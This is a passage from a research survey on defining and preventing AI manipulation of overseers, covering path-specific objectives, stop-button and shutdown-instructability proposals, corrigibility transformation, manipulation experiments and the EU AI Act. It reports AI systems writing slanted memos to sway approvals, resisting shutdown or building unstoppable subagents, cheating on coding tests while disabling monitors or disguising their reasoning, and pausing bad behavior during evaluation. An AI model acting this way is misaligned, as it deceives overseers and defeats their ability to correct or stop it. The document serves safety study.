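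Harms now considers the formula critically flawed, partly because it compares the AI's actions with doing nothing. Teaching someone the history of philosophy can change their values, which lowers the score. Protecting them from someone else's manipulation also lowers it, because an AI that did nothing would have let the manipulation succeed. In the extreme case, the AI would have to manipulate the person into the values that others would have produced in its absence.

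This problem is worse when a second assistant would manipulate the overseer if the first did not. Suppose assistants A and B would each change the overseer's values in the same way. If A does so, the similarity score stays at 1, because B would have had the same effect. If A instead shields the overseer from B, the score falls, so the comparison penalizes A for preventing the manipulation but not for carrying it out.

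Harms suggests comparing the AI with one that does nothing for the present moment only. A refuge the AI had already built for someone would still exist in the comparison, so the AI could protect people when they asked it to. This does not help with overdetermination, because if both assistants influence the overseer at the same moment, removing A's influence for that moment still leaves B's.

### Path-specific objectives

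Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, aim to protect "delicate" parts of the world, such as a person's political beliefs. A variable is delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and easy to harm it by deliberate influence. People may disagree about which beliefs are best, or the law may forbid deliberate influence, as it does with some market prices. A designer can make sure that the agent gains nothing by changing a person's beliefs, instead of rewarding the right ones.

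Let Z be the protected variable, a an action the agent is considering, and ā the default action. The total effect on utility of choosing a instead of ā is

U_a − U_ā

Some of this effect may pass through Z. To exclude that part, we first work out Z_ā, the value Z would have had in the same context under the default action. We then fix Z at this value and let everything else respond to a. What remains is the path-specific effect:

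U_{a, Z_ā} − U_ā

The last term is the same for every a, so the agent only has to maximize the expected value of U_{a, Z_ā}. Because no path leads from the agent's action to Z in the model used for this calculation, the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. If the agent acts repeatedly, the designer must also assume a policy for its later actions and cut the indirect routes by which an early action could later affect Z.

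We can apply this to the approval case by protecting O, taking silence as the default and keeping U = O. In the plain version, O_ā is 0, so A earns 0 whatever it sends. In the overdetermined version, O_ā is 1 because of B's memo, so A earns 1 whatever it sends. Persuading the overseer earns A nothing extra in either version, and nobody has to decide which memo caused the approval.

But the objective doesn't rule out the slanted memo either. Sending it and staying silent score the same, so any small extra reward can decide which A does. The table shows how much A gains by sending a memo instead of staying silent if it again earns 0.2 for each memo delivered.

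| Chance that B is ready | Original objective | Penalty with λ = 2 | Path-specific objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | −0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The penalty deters A only when B cannot step in. The path-specific objective deters A in none of these cases, but it would deter A in all of them if each memo slightly reduced A's reward instead of adding 0.2. Under the original objective, an assistant without a backup would send the memo despite that reduction.

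Protecting O also removes the reward for persuading the overseer honestly. The developer could reward A for accuracy, as judged by a reviewer, but then A has an incentive to influence the reviewer. Protecting the overseer's preferences instead has a similar drawback, since true information can also change what people want.

A path-specific agent can still take advantage of the protected variable when it changes for other reasons. In a small simulated world, an agent wants to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. A long path earns 1 point and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and earns 10. Farquhar and colleagues protect the person's position by fixing it at its current value when they calculate the reward. Pushing the person then no longer seems to open the short path, so the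 agent takes the long one. If the person ends up in the river by accident, however, the agent takes the short path. An assistant trained this way could similarly use an approval that B had won, without having any reason to win one itself.

### Choosing the default and estimating the effects

Designers can estimate Z_ā by simulating what would happen under a policy they trust, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or assuming that Z stays as it is. The estimate must not depend on the agent's action, or the agent would again have an incentive to manipulate.

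The choice of default can also affect behavior that has nothing to do with persuasion. Suppose A earns a reward for preparing a work plan, but only if the overseer approves the proposal. If the default is silence and there is no B, the calculation fixes O at 0, so it gives A no reward for preparing a plan, even if an honest memo would have won approval. If B is ready, the calculation fixes O at 1, and A prepares the plan. A backup therefore no longer affects A's reward for persuasion, but it can still affect A's other behavior.

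Estimating the path-specific effect is a bigger problem because, as Farquhar and colleagues explain, experiments cannot identify it except over a single time step. Suppose an early memo changes the agenda of the next meeting, and the agenda affects both A's reward and the overseer's beliefs. The objective requires the agenda to affect the reward as if A had sent the memo, but to affect the beliefs as if it had not. In a real experiment, the meeting has only one agenda. A simulation can calculate both effects separately, but only if its designers have a good enough model. They also have to choose the variables, decide what deserves protection and measure the protected variable, which may be especially difficult for beliefs.

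Finally, the method is safe only if the protected variable Z is stable, that is, if side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. The agent may still change Z while pursuing something else. Farquhar and colleagues compare a suitable variable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a hammer. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think critically about influences from many directions. Proving that a system is stable remains an open problem.

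### The recommender experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated content recommender that other researchers had built, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on an article visit more often, and users become more interested in whatever the recommender shows them. A recommender can therefore do well by attracting predictable users and making their tastes more predictable. They trained a population of small neural networks as recommenders for 2,000 steps, replacing the worst with copies of the best every ten steps.

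The path-specific score protected users' preferences but not their loyalty, because winning loyalty through good service was considered fair. It counted the clicks a recommender would have received if it had not changed the preferences. Three estimates were tried for what the preferences would have been without the recommender's influence: the starting preferences, the preferences that random recommendations would have produced, and the preferences given by a rule under which each user's favorite topic slowly becomes more popular with that user.

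Over 100 repetitions, all three versions reduced preference drift by similar amounts compared with ordinary training. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better. None noticeably reduced accuracy or changed how loyalty developed, and each added less than 15% to training time. An earlier remedy moved the recommenders to different groups of users at every step. It slowed learning and reduced drift at first, but eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and drift increased.

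Users' preferences never stopped drifting, because the simulation is unstable by design. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat, and accurate ones changed them faster by showing people the same topics more often. In this experiment, removing the incentive reduced the influence on users, but they still became more interested in whatever they saw.

### Correlated variables

Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman showed that the influence can return even when the diagram contains no incentive. In their example, an AI system chooses opponents for new players of a mobile game and earns more when the players buy expensive items. It can match a new player with an expert who uses a longsword or one who uses a flashy weapon that costs more but is no better. A player who loses to the flashy weapon tends to overrate it and buy it.

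To remove this incentive, the designers instruct the system to predict purchases as if the player's ranking of the weapons had not changed. This works if the flashy weapon is also a sword. Either opponent teaches the player the same thing about swords, so only a change in the ranking could make the player pay more. With the original ranking restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword with either opponent.

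Now suppose the flashy weapon is a mace. Losing to it changes the player's ranking and also begins to teach the player how to use a mace. The table adds prices of $10 and $50 for illustration.

| Opponent's weapon | Player's skills | Player's ranking | Purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longsword | Sword | Original | Longsword, $10 |
| Mace | Mace | Overrates the mace | Mace, $50 |
| Mace, as the objective imagines it | Mace | Original | Never observed |

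The objective depends on the last row, for which the system has no data. In one model that fits the first two rows, players buy according to their ranking. This model predicts a $10 purchase in the last row, and the incentive disappears. In another model that fits the data equally well, players buy whatever they have learned to use. This model predicts a $50 purchase, so the system keeps choosing the opponent with the mace, just as if it were trying to distort the ranking.

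More data may not solve the problem. A few players might learn to use the mace without changing their ranking, but they would probably be unusual, such as an artist who buys the mace because it looks good. The system would then choose everyone's opponents based on that artist's behavior.

Slanted memos create the same difficulty. An overseer who forms a false belief from a memo usually also learns some arguments from it. If we protect the belief but not the knowledge of the arguments, a model trained on past approvals may attribute those approvals to the arguments. The assistant then has as much incentive as before to write slanted memos.

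Everitt and colleagues, who had proposed the original method, agreed that their concept of a control incentive leaves out side effects, and renamed it an "instrumental control incentive" to make this clear. Armstrong replied that the problem was more dangerous than this suggested, because the agent can learn to act as if it were deliberately manipulating the variable. Farquhar and colleagues later related the counterexample to stability and described side effects that the objective happens to reward as an important subject for future work.

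The renaming clarifies the concept but doesn't help developers avoid the result. The counterexample shows that even in a simple game, data can fail to reveal which causal model is correct. The definition of a path-specific objective still gives the right answer if the model is correct. Designers could protect the player's skills as well as the ranking, but each additional protected variable removes some legitimate reasons to prefer one opponent to another. If they protected everything that affected purchases, the system would do no better than choosing opponents at random.

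### A counterfactual stop button

An instruction to shut down is also a decision by an overseer, and an AI system that wants to finish its task has a reason to prevent it. One proposal trains the system in two kinds of simulated situation. In one kind, an intervention makes people want to press a stop button whatever the system does. In the other, an intervention ensures that nobody wants to. Let B be 1 if someone presses the button and the system shuts down, and let V be the system's original utility. The objective is

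B_s + V_f

where s marks the value when people want to stop the system and f the value when nobody does. Since the interventions determine what people want, the system can't increase its reward by changing it.

In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) analyze a very similar method called causal indifference, which they credit to Taylor. They treat it as a path-specific objective that blocks the path from the system's earlier actions to the human's instruction.

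Nate Soares, one of the researchers who introduced the idea that AI systems should accept correction, raised several objections to the stop-button proposal. One is that the system benefits from learning whether anyone will reach for the button, so it could frighten people and watch what they do. If they don't reach for it, the system knows that nobody will, and it can pursue V. The proposal's author answered that training should include runs in which people want to stop the system only later, so an early test would not show whether anyone will. Soares replied that the system would then have a reason to resist shutdown until it was sure.

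He also pointed out that people's wishes in the real world do depend on what the system does. A system trained only where they don't would be in an unfamiliar situation once deployed, so its good behavior in training would guarantee little. The problem with the mace is similar, because in both cases the objective relies on a separation that doesn't exist in reality.

Another objection is that the system could build a copy of itself without a stop button. The copy would pursue V, and the original could let people shut it down, so the system would do well in both situations. The author regarded this as a separate problem. Carey and Everitt address it by counting a system as shut down only if all its subagents have shut down too. The system then has a reason not to create subagents it can't shut down, although someone still has to recognize which programs count as its subagents.

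### When shutdown keeps people in control

Carey and Everitt also ask what a system must do for the option of shutting it down to protect people. Let H = 0 mean that the human requests shutdown and S = 0 that the system and its subagents shut down. U is now the human's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. They call a system "shutdown instructable" if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** The system always shuts down on request, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
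- **Vigilance:** The system ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, letting it continue has a lower expected utility than shutting it down.
- **Caution:** Shutting the system down would not leave the human below the neutral level on average, so E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Without the last condition, a system could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable. A vigilant human would then have no reason to switch it off, however badly it behaved in other ways.

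The conditions together guarantee that the human's expected utility is at least 0. Whenever continuing would be worse than shutting down, a vigilant human requests shutdown and an obedient system complies. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as shutting down. The human therefore does at least as well on average as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that the expected utility of always shutting down is at least 0.

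These conditions don't depend on who caused what, which matters in the overdetermined version. Suppose the approval lets assistant A continue working, and either slanted memo would keep the overseer from noticing that A should stop. If we treat B as part of A's environment, A fails the vigilance condition even though B's memo alone would have misled the overseer. By the same reasoning, B fails the condition for its own shutdown if the memos also hide the need to stop B. But A also fails if it stays silent while B misleads the overseer about A. A would have to correct the overseer's mistake to meet the condition, so the condition, like the rule discussed earlier, can become a duty to warn.

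Carey and Everitt prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a version of what Turner calls non-obstruction. Roughly, this means that if people's values changed without making them less vigilant, they would still do at least as well as under shutdown. A system can know what people want and still fail this condition. In Carey and Everitt's example, a chatbot manipulates a user into giving the wrong instruction, works out what the user really wants, and does the opposite of what the user said. The chatbot shuts down exactly when it should, but if the user came to care only about being obeyed, it would be worse than having no chatbot.

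The conditions still permit some manipulation. A system could influence a person's mood, preferences or instructions on other subjects if it did enough good to be worth keeping in operation. Carey and Everitt give the example of a system that cures cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. An assistant that wrote a slanted memo could also meet all three conditions if its overseer could still judge when to stop it and its work was beneficial overall.

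Causal indifference meets the conditions only under strong assumptions, because it gives the system no reason to keep people properly informed. Carey and Everitt therefore propose maximizing the system's reward subject to the three conditions. This works if some policy can satisfy them, but checking vigilance and caution requires the human's true utility function. A developer who had that function could train the system on it directly and would need a stop button much less. Carey and Everitt suggest several partial substitutes, including AI advisers that debate a plan's merits and penalties that favor small or reversible effects.

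### Newer objectives

Two newer methods limit how far into the future an agent's objective extends. *MONA* (2025) trains an agent to maximize the current step's reward, which includes a human's approval based on the action's likely long-term value. The paper proves that the agent has a control incentive on the current state and current rewards but not on later ones, whereas an ordinary agent has one on all of them. An assistant trained this way would have no reason to build an overseer's trust today to exploit it next week, but it would still have a reason to persuade whoever approves today's action.

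Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, proposes a way to change an agent's goal so that it accepts corrections. The agent first gains the ability to refuse any update to its goal without penalty. Its new reward for an action is Q(s, a₀), plus a small bonus δ if it accepts updates. Q(s, a₀) is the long-term value the action would have had in the current state s, under the original goal, if the agent had refused all updates, and a₀ is the action combined with that refusal.

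In a simple example, an agent must cross a tile that may trigger a request to shut down, and a button elsewhere disables such requests. Under its original goal, the agent crosses the tile and refuses to shut down. If the designers forbid refusal, it makes a detour to press the button. If they reward it for accepting requests, it may go back to trigger more of them. Under the new goal, the reward is calculated as if no request would have stopped the agent, so the detour would only waste time. The agent goes straight to its target and accepts a request if one comes.

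Hudson proves that this change does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. But the agent still has no reason to avoid an action that prevents updates if the action doesn't disadvantage it. For example, an assistant might have two equally easy ways to word a report, one of which leaves the overseer with nothing to correct. Hudson therefore recommends making it at least slightly disadvantageous for the agent to disrupt updates, which is easier to arrange for a button than for a choice of words. The method also does not change the agent's original goal. If an assistant's goal is to win approval for a proposal, and the approval does not change that goal, the assistant has as much reason as before to persuade the overseer.

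Hudson also tested the idea on language models, using coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Hudson told the models that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected a plan to cheat. The results are averages across Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo.

| Goal in the prompt | Cheated | Disabled the monitor | Tried to disguise their reasoning |
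|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests, with no mention of disabling the monitor | 91.7% | 0% | 16.2% |
| Pass the tests, with the option of disabling the monitor | 87.0% | 73.4% | 17.3% |
| Hudson's transformed version of the goal | 92.2% | 1.0% | 0.1% |

The models cheated about as often with the transformed goal, but they almost entirely stopped trying to avoid being caught. The method should have this effect, since passing the tests was still the goal. Hudson described the new goal only in the prompt, so the experiment shows how the models respond to the instruction. The effect of training models on the goal remains untested.

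## Causing a decision and manipulating a person

Suppose assistant A finds a flaw in a proposal and honestly warns the overseer, who would otherwise have approved it. The overseer refuses. The warning is a but-for cause of the refusal, so it is also an actual cause under the Halpern–Pearl definitions, the NESS family and productive actual causation. Only Halpern and Hitchcock's normality ranking could change this result. If A had a duty to warn, silence would have been less normal than the warning, so the ranking would rule out the only witness, the case in which A stays silent. But clearing A this way means denying that the warning changed the overseer's mind, which it did.

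An honest memo that wins approval has the same equation as a slanted one, O = A. So even if a definition handled every case of preemption correctly, we could not use it to identify which memo manipulated the overseer. An attempt at manipulation also doesn't have to cause anything. In the preempted version, B's slanted memo is just as dishonest even though the overseer never opened it.

### Incentive, intent, covertness and harm

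*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts existing definitions of manipulation along four axes. It doesn't propose a single definition, and it identifies problems with including each axis in a definition.

The first axis is whether training rewards the system for changing people's behavior, beliefs or preferences. Carroll and colleagues use the instrumental control incentive for this, but warn that examining the objective alone may not reveal manipulation, because a language model can also learn it by imitating internet text. A system may also fail to act on an incentive it has. More time makes manipulation easier, since a recommender can't make someone addicted in one step but might over many.

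Under one definition, a system has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behavior affects some objective, which excludes accidents. Some definitions of manipulation require an intention to manipulate, while the philosopher Baron requires only an aim and recklessness about how to achieve it. Baron's definition would cover an assistant that shortens its memo to finish quickly, knowing that the short version will mislead the overseer.

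Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Covertness helps distinguish manipulation from persuasion, which people usually notice and can resist. It is hard to measure, partly because asking people whether an AI system influenced them may prompt them to say yes. It can also be unclear what has to be hidden for influence to count as covert. For example, an overseer who reads a slanted memo knows that it argues for approval, but not what it leaves out.

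Definitions also differ on the last axis, harm. Making organ donation the default increases registrations because changing a default takes effort. Some people would call this beneficial manipulation, and others would say it does harm by bypassing people's deliberation.

A backup affects some of these axes but not covertness. If B is certain to have a memo ready, A has no incentive to influence the approval and, under the formal definitions of intention, doesn't intend it. Removing A's memo would not have made the overseer better off either. But the memo is as covert as it would be without B, because covertness depends on what the overseer fails to notice about the memo that arrived.

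### Google DeepMind's experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) defines manipulation by how it works. Rational persuasion gives people facts and sound reasons they can examine, while manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. Under this definition, manipulation always involves "process harm", because it fails to respect people's ability to deliberate. It involves "outcome harm" only if it changes a belief or action in a way that is bad for the person.

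The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health. Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, such as how far they supported a policy or which of two invented food supplements they preferred. The researchers then assigned them at random to one of three conditions:

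- **Explicit steering:** Participants chatted with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative techniques.
- **Non-explicit steering:** The model had a hidden goal, but its instructions didn't mention those techniques and told it not to deceive participants or invent misinformation.
- **Control:** Participants read a set of cards that favored one side.

Chats lasted at least five exchanges. Afterward, participants gave their view again and decided whether to act on it. In the policy studies, for example, they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus to a campaign group. The researchers explained at the end that the group did not exist.

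The researchers measured how often the model tried to manipulate people, which they call propensity, by having another language model check every response in the policy studies for eight techniques. These included appeals to fear or guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one technique appeared in 30.3% of responses with explicit steering and 8.8% of responses without it.

They measured success, or efficacy, by comparing the chats with the cards:

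| Domain | Chats compared with cards | Explicit compared with non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Both kinds of chat changed more beliefs and won more petition signatures | No significant difference |
| Finance | Both kinds changed more beliefs and led more people to invest their bonus | Explicit steering strengthened existing beliefs more often; no significant difference in reversing beliefs or in investment |
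| Health | Explicit steering reversed more beliefs; non-explicit steering strengthened fewer | Explicit steering reversed more beliefs |

In the policy studies, the instruction to manipulate made manipulative responses more than three times as common but did not detectably change what people believed or did. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that evaluators should measure propensity and efficacy separately. Results also differed between countries, especially between India and the other two, so a test in one country may not predict what happens in another.

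People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it made them doubt their surroundings or disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. The model may have used appeals to fear and guilt mainly when people were already resisting its arguments.

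The efficacy figures include every kind of persuasion, not only manipulation. A participant may have changed their mind because of a good argument in the same conversation as a false promise, and no condition used a model without a hidden goal for comparison. Comparing the chats with the cards is also like applying a but-for test to a whole group. If a chat reversed someone's view but the cards would have done so too, that person doesn't add to the difference between the conditions. The figures therefore measure how much more effective the chats were than another one-sided source, and may understate how many people the chats actually persuaded.

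### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Under Article 5(1)(a), the technique must have the objective or effect of distorting people's behavior by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must thereby cause them to take a decision "that they would not have otherwise taken", in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

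This ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to the changes, reports that nothing already in force was rolled back. The amendment also added two prohibitions to Article 5. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) reports that these apply from 2 December 2026.

The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, interpret the ban as covering manipulation that nobody intended, since a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or because they earn it more reward. In one of the Commission's examples, a system learns to recognize when someone is evaluating it and pauses its undesirable behavior until the evaluation is over. Such a system may fall under the ban if significant harm is reasonably likely. A chatbot that occasionally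 makes up facts generally does not, provided its developer has warned users and taken suitable precautions.

An honest warning does not violate this article, even though it causes a decision, because it uses none of the listed techniques. A slanted memo might count as deceptive even if every sentence in it is true. The Commission takes guidance from EU consumer law, under which accurate information can be misleading if its presentation distorts people's decisions.

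Suppose the approval in the preempted version of the approval case leads to significant harm. A's memo deceived the overseer, but without it the overseer would have read B's memo and approved anyway. Read literally, the article has the same gap as the but-for test. It doesn't cover A, because the overseer would have made the same decision without A's memo, and it doesn't cover B, because nobody read B's memo. It also wouldn't cover two deceptive memos in the overdetermined version.

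One way to close this gap is to read "otherwise" as "if no system had used a deceptive technique". The overseer would then have refused, so the approval meets the condition. Under this reading, B's unread memo still falls outside the ban if we also require that the technique itself impaired the overseer's judgment.

The Commission's guidelines suggest another approach, because under them the effects need not have occurred as long as the technique is likely to have them or capable of having them. The usual test is the technique's effect on an average person. An authority could therefore ask whether A's memos tend to make overseers approve things they would otherwise refuse, and ignore that B had a memo ready on this occasion. B's system could fall under the ban for the same reason. The authority would then be assessing a general tendency, which it could test by experiment, instead of actual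 causation.

Neither reading is certain to prevail. The Commission also requires a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behavior and the harm. If every customer runs A and B together, A's developer could argue that A alone is not capable of changing a decision. The Commission says authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Still, it would be strange if a company could make a deceptive system lawful by installing a second one.

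### When does a decision harm someone?

The law's requirement of significant harm raises the same problem. Carroll and colleagues quote a counterfactual definition of harm by Richens and others, under which an action harms a person if and only if that person would have been better off overall without it. If the approval is bad for the overseer, A's memo harms the overseer in the plain version but not in the preempted version, where the overseer would have been just as badly off without it. B's memo does no harm either, so by this definition nobody has harmed the overseer, despite the loss.

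Some philosophers reply that the events harm the person together. They look for the smallest group of events without which the person would have been better off. This works well when the overseer reads both memos. But in the preempted version, the smallest group still contains both memos, so B's unread memo counts as part of what harmed the overseer. *Plural harm* gives general reasons to doubt that this approach can solve either problem.

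Beckers, Chockler and Halpern instead define harm through actual causation. Roughly, an action harms someone if it, rather than some alternative, caused an outcome worse for them than a default level of well-being. In the preempted version, A's memo is an actual cause of the approval, so it harms the overseer. Any problem with the account's definition of cause is also a problem for its definition of harm, and someone has to choose the default.

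The table assumes that approval is bad for the overseer and that refusal leaves them at the default level.

| Action | Causes the decision | Counterfactual harm | Causal harm | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest warning that leads to a refusal | Yes | No | No | No |
| Honest memo that wins approval, flaw unknown to everyone | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A's slanted memo, no backup | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
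| A's slanted memo, B's memo ready but unread | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| B's unread slanted memo | No | No | No | Yes |

The second row shows why even a correct account of harm would not identify manipulation. An honest assistant can cause a harmful decision when nobody knows about the flaw. A slanted memo, meanwhile, might win approval for a proposal that turns out to benefit the overseer, and Akbulut and colleagues would still call the memo's slant a process harm.

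Thieme (2024), in *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit*, argued that the counterfactual account goes wrong by judging every act by the same criterion, when only some alternatives are relevant to the question a situation raises. Thieme (2026), in *The New Challenge of Preemption and Overdetermination*, argues that no version of the account can fully handle these cases, because harm also depends on grounding, the relation between a fact and the more basic facts that make it true. This might support saying that the overseer's reliance on A's memo is what makes the approval ill-informed, whatever B had ready.

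According to LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), the philosopher Adam Wingårdh thinks objections from special cases have limited force, but he criticizes the counterfactual account on other grounds.

### Does manipulation have an exact definition?

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, doubts that any of these conditions could be made precise enough for a very capable AI system. He is looking for a "True Name", alignment researchers' term for a definition that still works when a powerful system searches for ways around it. He guesses that manipulation has no True Name, or at least none that would help with alignment.

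Byrnes notes that people's goals are partly unsettled and open to influence. Both good advice and brainwashing can change what someone wants. He thinks people tell the two apart by tracing an action back to somebody's free will. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, we feel the press really came from Bob. This intuition treats free will as a first cause, but every human decision has earlier causes. The better an AI system can predict how people respond to what it says, the less use it will have for the idea that their choices start with them.

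Definitions of actual cause don't supply the missing starting point. Bob's lie and Ahmed's button press are both causes of whatever the button does, and the equations don't identify either one as the origin.

People also label influence according to whether they like the result, so one person may call a conversation "counsel" while another calls it "manipulation". Byrnes worries that an AI system could label its own influence in the same way, gradually changing what people value while classifying everything it does to them as helpful advice.

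Byrnes considers several alternatives. He argues that Harms's comparison with an AI that does nothing would penalize even true information that changes what someone wants. Another option is an AI system that doesn't care what people end up wanting, but Byrnes thinks people will need AI systems to explain difficult and surprising facts, and that a system can't do this well without caring whether its listeners understand. A system that learned from human judgments about good and bad influence could slowly change those judgments.

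Harms replied in the comments that his proposal concerns people's basic values, not their plans. Under the proposal, an AI system may tell you that a store is closed, which changes your plan to go there, but it should not tell you intense stories about pigs suffering to change how much you care about pigs. Byrnes added a note to the post saying that he may have overstated his criticism, but he still considers the distinction too abstract to build into the kind of AI he studies, which would resemble a human brain. He offers no opinion about language models.

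John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, gave an indirect argument that an exact definition of manipulation exists. An intelligent system solves problems by dividing them into smaller ones. If the parts working on these kept overwriting one another's goals, the system would achieve little, so any powerful intelligence must have found some way for its parts to avoid manipulating one another. Byrnes answered that the brain doesn't contain such separate parts, and that people keep their larger goal in the back of their minds while working on a smaller one. Wentworth pointed out that people often do lose sight of the larger goal. Even if he is right, his argument doesn't provide the definition.

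Another commenter showed that at least one kind of manipulation can be described without appealing to free will. In this kind, an AI system says something false or incomplete, a person predictably forms a false belief, and the person acts on that belief in a way that serves the system's preferences. This description fits the slanted memo well, but it doesn't cover a system that changes people's values by telling them only true things, which Harms also worries about.

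Another proposed test is whether the result depends on the listener. A manipulator that wants a world full of pink ponies will adapt its arguments until anyone it talks to agrees, whereas honest advice leads people with different values to different choices. The test would catch an assistant that slants its arguments to persuade each overseer, but it needs some exception for strong evidence. A clear demonstration that a bridge is about to collapse should persuade everyone to stay off it.

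Several commenters thought people could judge the unclear cases themselves, since an AI system that honestly reported anything its user might consider manipulative would give that user many chances to object. Others replied that a capable system could influence which questions the user asks, or find methods that the user would not recognize as manipulation.

One comment described a proposal from ARC Theory, an alignment research group, that makes this harder. Roughly, the AI system takes an action only if most of the person's future selves would approve of it, counting the future selves that would result from every action the system could have taken. Suppose the system is considering showing the person an extremely persuasive advertisement for filling the world with paperclips. Most of the future selves would not have seen the advertisement, so it would not stop them from rejecting that world.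 But if a backup system would show the same advertisement whenever the first did not, all the future selves would have seen it, and they might all approve.
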